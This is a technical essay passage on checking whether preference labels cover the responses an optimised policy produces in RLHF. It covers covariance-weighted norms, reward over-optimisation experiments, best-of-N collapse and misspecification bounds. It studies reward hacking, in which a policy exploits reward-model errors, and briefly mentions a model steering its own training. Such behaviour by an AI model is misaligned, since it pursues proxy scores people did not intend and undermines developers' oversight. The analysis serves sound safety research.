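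Most of the information the labels give about ordinary responses therefore seems to lie in a small part of the feature space. This is reassuring for predictions on similar data, but an optimised policy may move along the remaining directions. In the invented spectrum, two directions account for more than 90% of the total information but almost none of the uncertainty about the optimised response.

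A spectrum of single responses is not a substitute for one of differences. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) compares the two in language models, using conceptors, which are matrices that record how strongly activations vary in each direction. In all 21 combinations of model and target behaviour, the paired differences spread over more directions. The covariance of a difference shows why the spectra need not agree:

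Cov(U − V) = Cov(U) + Cov(V) − Cov(U, V) − Cov(V, U).

The last two terms remove whatever the responses share, such as the topic of the prompt.

#### Norms during training

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) tested the norm on a reward model most directly, in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They used a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy on its labels. They then optimised a policy against the proxy with PPO and scored its responses with both models. The proxy's scores kept rising after the larger model's scores had started to fall, and the covariance-weighted norm of the responses rose along with the gap between the two scores. An ensemble of three smaller reward models tracked the gap less closely, particularly on summarisation.

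The norm and the gap both grow during training, which is good evidence that the norm tracks the policy's drift, but weaker evidence that it identifies which responses are overrated at any one step. Zhang and colleagues also sum the outer products of single responses instead of differences between responses, so their matrix wrongly counts variation between prompts as information.

AdvPO uses the norm in training. It maximises the lowest advantage over a set of reference responses within a confidence ellipsoid, which is close to pessimistic maximum likelihood. Judged by a combination of GPT-4 and people, it beat PPO on 75% of summaries and lost on 18%. Some of that benefit came from the reference responses. Against a version of PPO that also used them, AdvPO won 55% and lost 39%, which is a fairer measure of the benefit of pessimism.

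*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a related quantity, the Mahalanobis distance, which is the covariance-weighted norm measured from the average response of the model before reinforcement learning. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses its hidden layer to discard information that does not help predict preferences. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, responses that GPT-4 flagged as reward hacking lay far from the starting model's responses in this compressed space. Penalising the distance during training improved results by varying amounts. With Llama 2 7B, the penalised version won 28% of comparisons against InfoRM alone and lost 24% on helpfulness prompts, and won 39% and lost 16% on harmlessness prompts. The rest were ties.

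Miao and colleagues did not find these outliers in ordinary reward models. This does not necessarily contradict the results for AdvPO, because the two experiments measured different things. An average norm can rise during training without separating individual bad responses from good ones. The experiments also used different reference points. Distance from the starting model's responses does not measure how much information the preference labels provide, because a response can be typical of the starting model and still have a feature that did not vary within any labelled pair.

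#### Novel responses and useful ones

A large norm means a response is unusual, and many unusual responses are bad. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), Tuyls, Foster and colleagues tested the norm as a guide to exploration on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the answers. They represented each response by averaged hidden states, as DEPO does, and repeatedly picked the response with the largest norm given those already picked. With Qwen-2.5-14B, this roughly halved the number of answers they had to check before finding a correct one on four of the five benchmarks.

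The benefit depended on the features. Strong models almost always benefited, but weak ones such as Qwen-2.5-0.5B gained nothing or did worse. The method also failed to help when the responses came from high-temperature sampling, which makes a model's choices more random. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent text looks novel in the feature space without being more likely to contain a correct answer. A developer checking a reward model therefore has reason to label responses where both the norm and the predicted reward are high, since random text with a low predicted reward is unlikely to mislead the policy.

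In their experiments, averaging features over all tokens was more than twice as sample-efficient as using only the last token's features. A reward model's head usually takes only the last token's features as input, so those are the right ones for computing its standard errors, but averaged features can serve as a second check for novelty.

### The case for realistic assumptions

The best defence of coverage assumptions is that preference training starts from a capable model. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, argue that RLHF typically refines a strong reference model instead of teaching entirely new capabilities, so it is natural to consider only policies in a controlled neighbourhood of that model. They assume that the density ratio of every policy in this neighbourhood is bounded and that the reward model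 is a linear head on fixed features. Developers who freeze the language model and train only a light head already use a reward model of this form.

Best-of-N sampling fits this defence well. It draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. A response with probability q under the reference policy appears among the N draws with probability at most Nq. The density ratio of best-of-N to the reference is therefore at most N, and its KL divergence from the reference is at most ln N, or 4.6 for N = 100.

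An even weaker assumption is enough for some purposes. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, require only that the reference policy produce a good response with probability at least γ for almost every prompt. Then

N ≥ ln(1/ε)/γ

draws contain a good response with probability at least 1 − ε. For γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, 93 draws are enough. This condition does not mention features or density ratios, and it is plausible for everyday requests to a strong model.

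The learner must still recognise the good response. Hanneke and colleagues prove when labelled data make this possible, assuming that rewards are 0 or 1 and that the true reward belongs to a known class. Their training data consist of sets of N reference responses, all labelled, so the learner trains on the same selection problem it will face later. A reward model trained on single pairs from a different source has no such guarantee.

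The assumption about eigenvalues is harder to defend than the one about nearby policies. Cho and Sun assume that the average outer product of feature differences has smallest eigenvalue λ > 0. Their proof requires at least (32L²/λ)·ln(d/ρ) comparisons, where d is the number of features, L bounds the length of a feature vector, and ρ is the permitted failure probability. If feature vectors have length at most one, λ cannot exceed 2/d. Gemma-2B, the model in their experiments, has 2,048 features, so with L = 1 and ρ = 0.05 the proof requires at least 348,000 comparisons. If λ is one in a million, it requires about 340 million.

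How close the policy stays to its starting point also depends on the training method. Tuyls and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning moved a model towards responses that were already likely under the base model, while adding their exploration bonus moved it towards less likely ones. The defence is therefore more convincing for light preference tuning than for training designed to find new behaviour.

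### Over-optimisation near the starting model

The defence also needs the preference labels to cover the neighbourhood of the reference policy. Developers often reuse preference data that other models generated. When they do, a policy can stay close to its starting point and still move into a region with hardly any labels.

Rashidinejad and Tian construct an example with three responses in which the worst one is compared only once. If its true reward is 1 lower than that of the response it is compared with, people still prefer it 27% of the time. When that happens, DPO and several related methods raise its probability. The resulting policy loses more than 0.15 in reward with a probability of about 10%, however many other comparisons the data contain.

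The policies in this example cannot move far from the initial model. No policy in the class gives any response a probability above 58%, so the density ratio never exceeds 1.73 if the initial model chooses uniformly, as in the illustration. A small divergence therefore does not protect against a bad label in a region with little data. χPO, which uses a χ² penalty, also fails here for some penalty weights. Its guarantee assumes that the preference data come from the initial policy, which is false in this example.

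Rashidinejad and Tian also prove that training can damage a model that is already optimal. If the data hardly cover a good response and one label happens to mark it as rejected, the same methods lower its probability. It is therefore worth running step 4 on pairs of reference responses before any optimisation starts, to check whether the labels cover the reference policy.

#### Best-of-N with a rare error

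Over-optimisation can happen even when the labels come from the reference policy. Suppose a good response has probability 5%, and a bad response that the reward model ranks above all others has probability 0.1%. All other responses are mediocre, and the model ranks them correctly. Best-of-N succeeds if the draws include a good response and no overrated one:

| N | At least one good response | No overrated response | Success |
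|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 99.9% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 99% | 40% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 37% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Predicted reward keeps rising as N grows, while true quality rises and then collapses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this general pattern for both best-of-N and reinforcement learning in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023).

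The reward model in the table looks accurate on average. If it overrates the bad response by 3, its mean squared error under the reference policy is only 0.009. At N = 1,000, the bad response wins 63% of the time, which raises the mean squared error to 5.7. The error grows by a factor of 632, which is the density ratio for the bad response. The guarantee based on density ratios allows a factor of up to 1,000, so it is correct but too weak to rule out an error this large.

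### What the check can miss

#### Distinctions that the features have lost

The procedure's most troublesome failure occurs when the reward model cannot distinguish two responses, because coverage then looks perfect. Suppose the hidden layer maps Response A, which lists the steps, and Response C, which adds the warning, to the same vector. Then u and the standard error are both zero. Training on data in which warnings never mattered could produce such a layer.

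Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's excess prediction loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from responses that people distinguish but that share a feature vector. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no single reward can reproduce, such as a cycle. Adding features lowers the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost, because it exposes more disagreements among labelers.

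Their example uses the same three feature vectors as the router question. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. With only the first feature, A and C are identical, and the best prediction for every pair is 50%. With both features, the model can distinguish all three responses, but the best prediction is still 50% because the preferences form a cycle. Adding the second feature therefore leaves the total loss unchanged and moves all of it from embedding loss to agreement cost. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of dimensions.

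A developer can look for lost distinctions without labels by changing only the property of interest in a response, such as the warning, and measuring how far the feature vector moves. They can also repeat the check with features from a language model that has not seen the preference data. Luo and colleagues obtained useful reward heads from the hidden states of an ordinary instruction-tuned model, so such features contain relevant information. If optimised responses look novel in those features but not in the reward model's own, the reward model may have merged responses that people would distinguish.

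The InfoRM results complicate this advice, because reward hacking became easier to detect after the model discarded information. Discarding information can remove irrelevant variation that hides an outlier, or it can remove the feature that distinguishes the outlier. Developers can use edited responses to check which has happened, but only for the properties they think to test.

#### Confidence that comes from regularisation

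A ridge penalty makes the computed norm finite even in a direction with no data. In the invented spectrum, adding a penalty of 1 to each eigenvalue of H lowers the optimised pair's standard error from 0.59 to 0.22 with no new labels. The ordinary pair's standard error barely changes.

The smaller number is justified if the developer has good reason to believe that each weight of the linear head has magnitude of about 1 or less. Usually, though, the penalty was chosen only because it made training stable. Recomputing the norm with smaller penalties shows how much the result depends on that choice. The optimised pair's standard error is 0.33 with a penalty of 0.1, and 0.47 with a penalty of 0.01. A change this large means that most of the apparent confidence comes from the penalty.

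Full rank does not guarantee good coverage either. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) justifies positive-definite covariances by assuming that the samples do not all lie in a hyperplane. Real hidden states nearly always satisfy this when there are more samples than features and a little numerical variation. The invented spectrum also satisfies it, even though its smallest eigenvalue is 100,000 times smaller than its largest.

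#### Rare and severe failures

Most coverage coefficients control an average, and a response that occurs once in a thousand draws hardly affects that average. Random testing also needs many samples to find such responses. After 3,000 random responses without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand.

Optimisation can greatly reduce the number of responses people need to check to find overrated ones. In the best-of-N example, 100 random reference responses contain 0.1 overrated ones on average, while the winners of 100 best-of-1,000 draws contain about 63. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a developer can train a policy hard against the reward model, label what it produces and discard the policy. This stress test, like the coverage theory as a whole, assumes that the sampler does not choose its outputs to influence its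 own training.

It also finds only failures that the reward model overrates. If the model gives a harmful response the same score as a harmless one, optimisation does not favour either, and the harmful response stays as rare as before. For prompts where mistakes are severe, a developer can compute H and the norms separately, so that thousands of easy comparisons do not hide a shortage of relevant ones. The highest norms in that group are more informative than their average. A norm measures uncertainty about reward, not the harm an error would cause, so someone still has to decide which prompts belong in the group.

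### When the linear model is wrong

No amount of coverage repairs a reward that is not linear in the features. Suppose every candidate's true reward is θ'φ plus a departure of at most ε in either direction. Let a developer collect unlimited ratings under a G-optimal design π, which keeps every squared norm φ'Σ⁻¹φ at or below d. Noise then averages out, but the departures do not. With η(b) for the departure of candidate b, the least-squares prediction for a vector φ is off from θ'φ by

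sum over b of π(b)·φ'Σ⁻¹φ(b)·η(b).

Each |η(b)| is at most ε, so this is at most ε times the average of |φ'Σ⁻¹φ(b)| under the design. That average is at most the root mean square of φ'Σ⁻¹φ(b), which is √(φ'Σ⁻¹φ). The error is therefore at most ε√d, plus up to ε for the candidate's own departure.

The bound is attainable. Let the candidates be the d unit vectors along the axes and one mixed response with features (1, …, 1)/√d. Rating the unit vectors equally often is an optimal design, with a squared norm of d for every candidate. If θ is zero, each unit vector has a true reward of ε and the mixed response has a true reward of zero, the fitted weights are all ε. The model then predicts

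d·ε/√d = ε√d

for the mixed response. With ε = 0.05 and d = 1,024, that is 1.6. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a difference of 0.05 corresponds to a win rate of 51%, and a difference of 1.6 to one of 83%. Departures too small to notice in any single rating can thus add up to a confident mistake.

If each real departure is +ε or −ε at random, the departures mostly cancel and the typical error for the mixed response is only ε. But a language model can produce a huge variety of responses, and for any pattern of signs there may be a combination of features in which all the errors add up. Optimising a policy for predicted reward tends to favour such combinations. The error measured on random test responses would then be much smaller than the one that matters after optimisation.

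Adding features helps only if the fit improves fast enough. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 features doubles √d, so ε must halve to keep the bound the same. When labels in well-covered directions contradict the reward model, as in the example with 45 wins out of 100, the developer needs better features or a nonlinear model. They also need labels on the optimised responses, because the covariance-weighted norm doesn't measure departures from linearity.

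### Tasks with several steps

Good feature coverage guarantees even less when a learner has to estimate the long-run value of a sequence of decisions. In *What Are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2021), Wang, Foster and Kakade study fixed logs of H-step tasks. They assume that the value of every policy is exactly linear in d known features, and that the smallest eigenvalue of the data's feature covariance is 1/d, the largest possible for features of length one. They prove that even under these assumptions, estimating a policy's value to within a constant error can require on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples.

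In the construction, each step has d/2 ordinary states and one special state that never appears in the log. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the ordinary ones divided by √(d/2), so if each ordinary state has value v, linearity gives the special state value v√(d/2). Each ordinary state can lead to the next step's special state, so this factor compounds over the H steps, and an average final reward of about (d/2)^(−H/2) produces a starting value of about 1. The log contains final rewards only from ordinary states, each +1 or −1. Distinguishing such a small average from zero takes about (d/2)ᴴ rewards, which is ten billion with 20 features and ten steps.

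Ordinary preference training largely avoids this problem because it treats a whole response as one action, so H is 1. The result matters for conversations and tool-using agents if a developer estimates the value of intermediate steps from a fixed log. Even then, the exponential lower bound no longer applies if the linear class can also represent the regression target at every step, as the guarantee based on C_all assumes. That condition depends on how rewards and transitions fit the features, so a developer cannot confirm it from the spectrum of the features alone.
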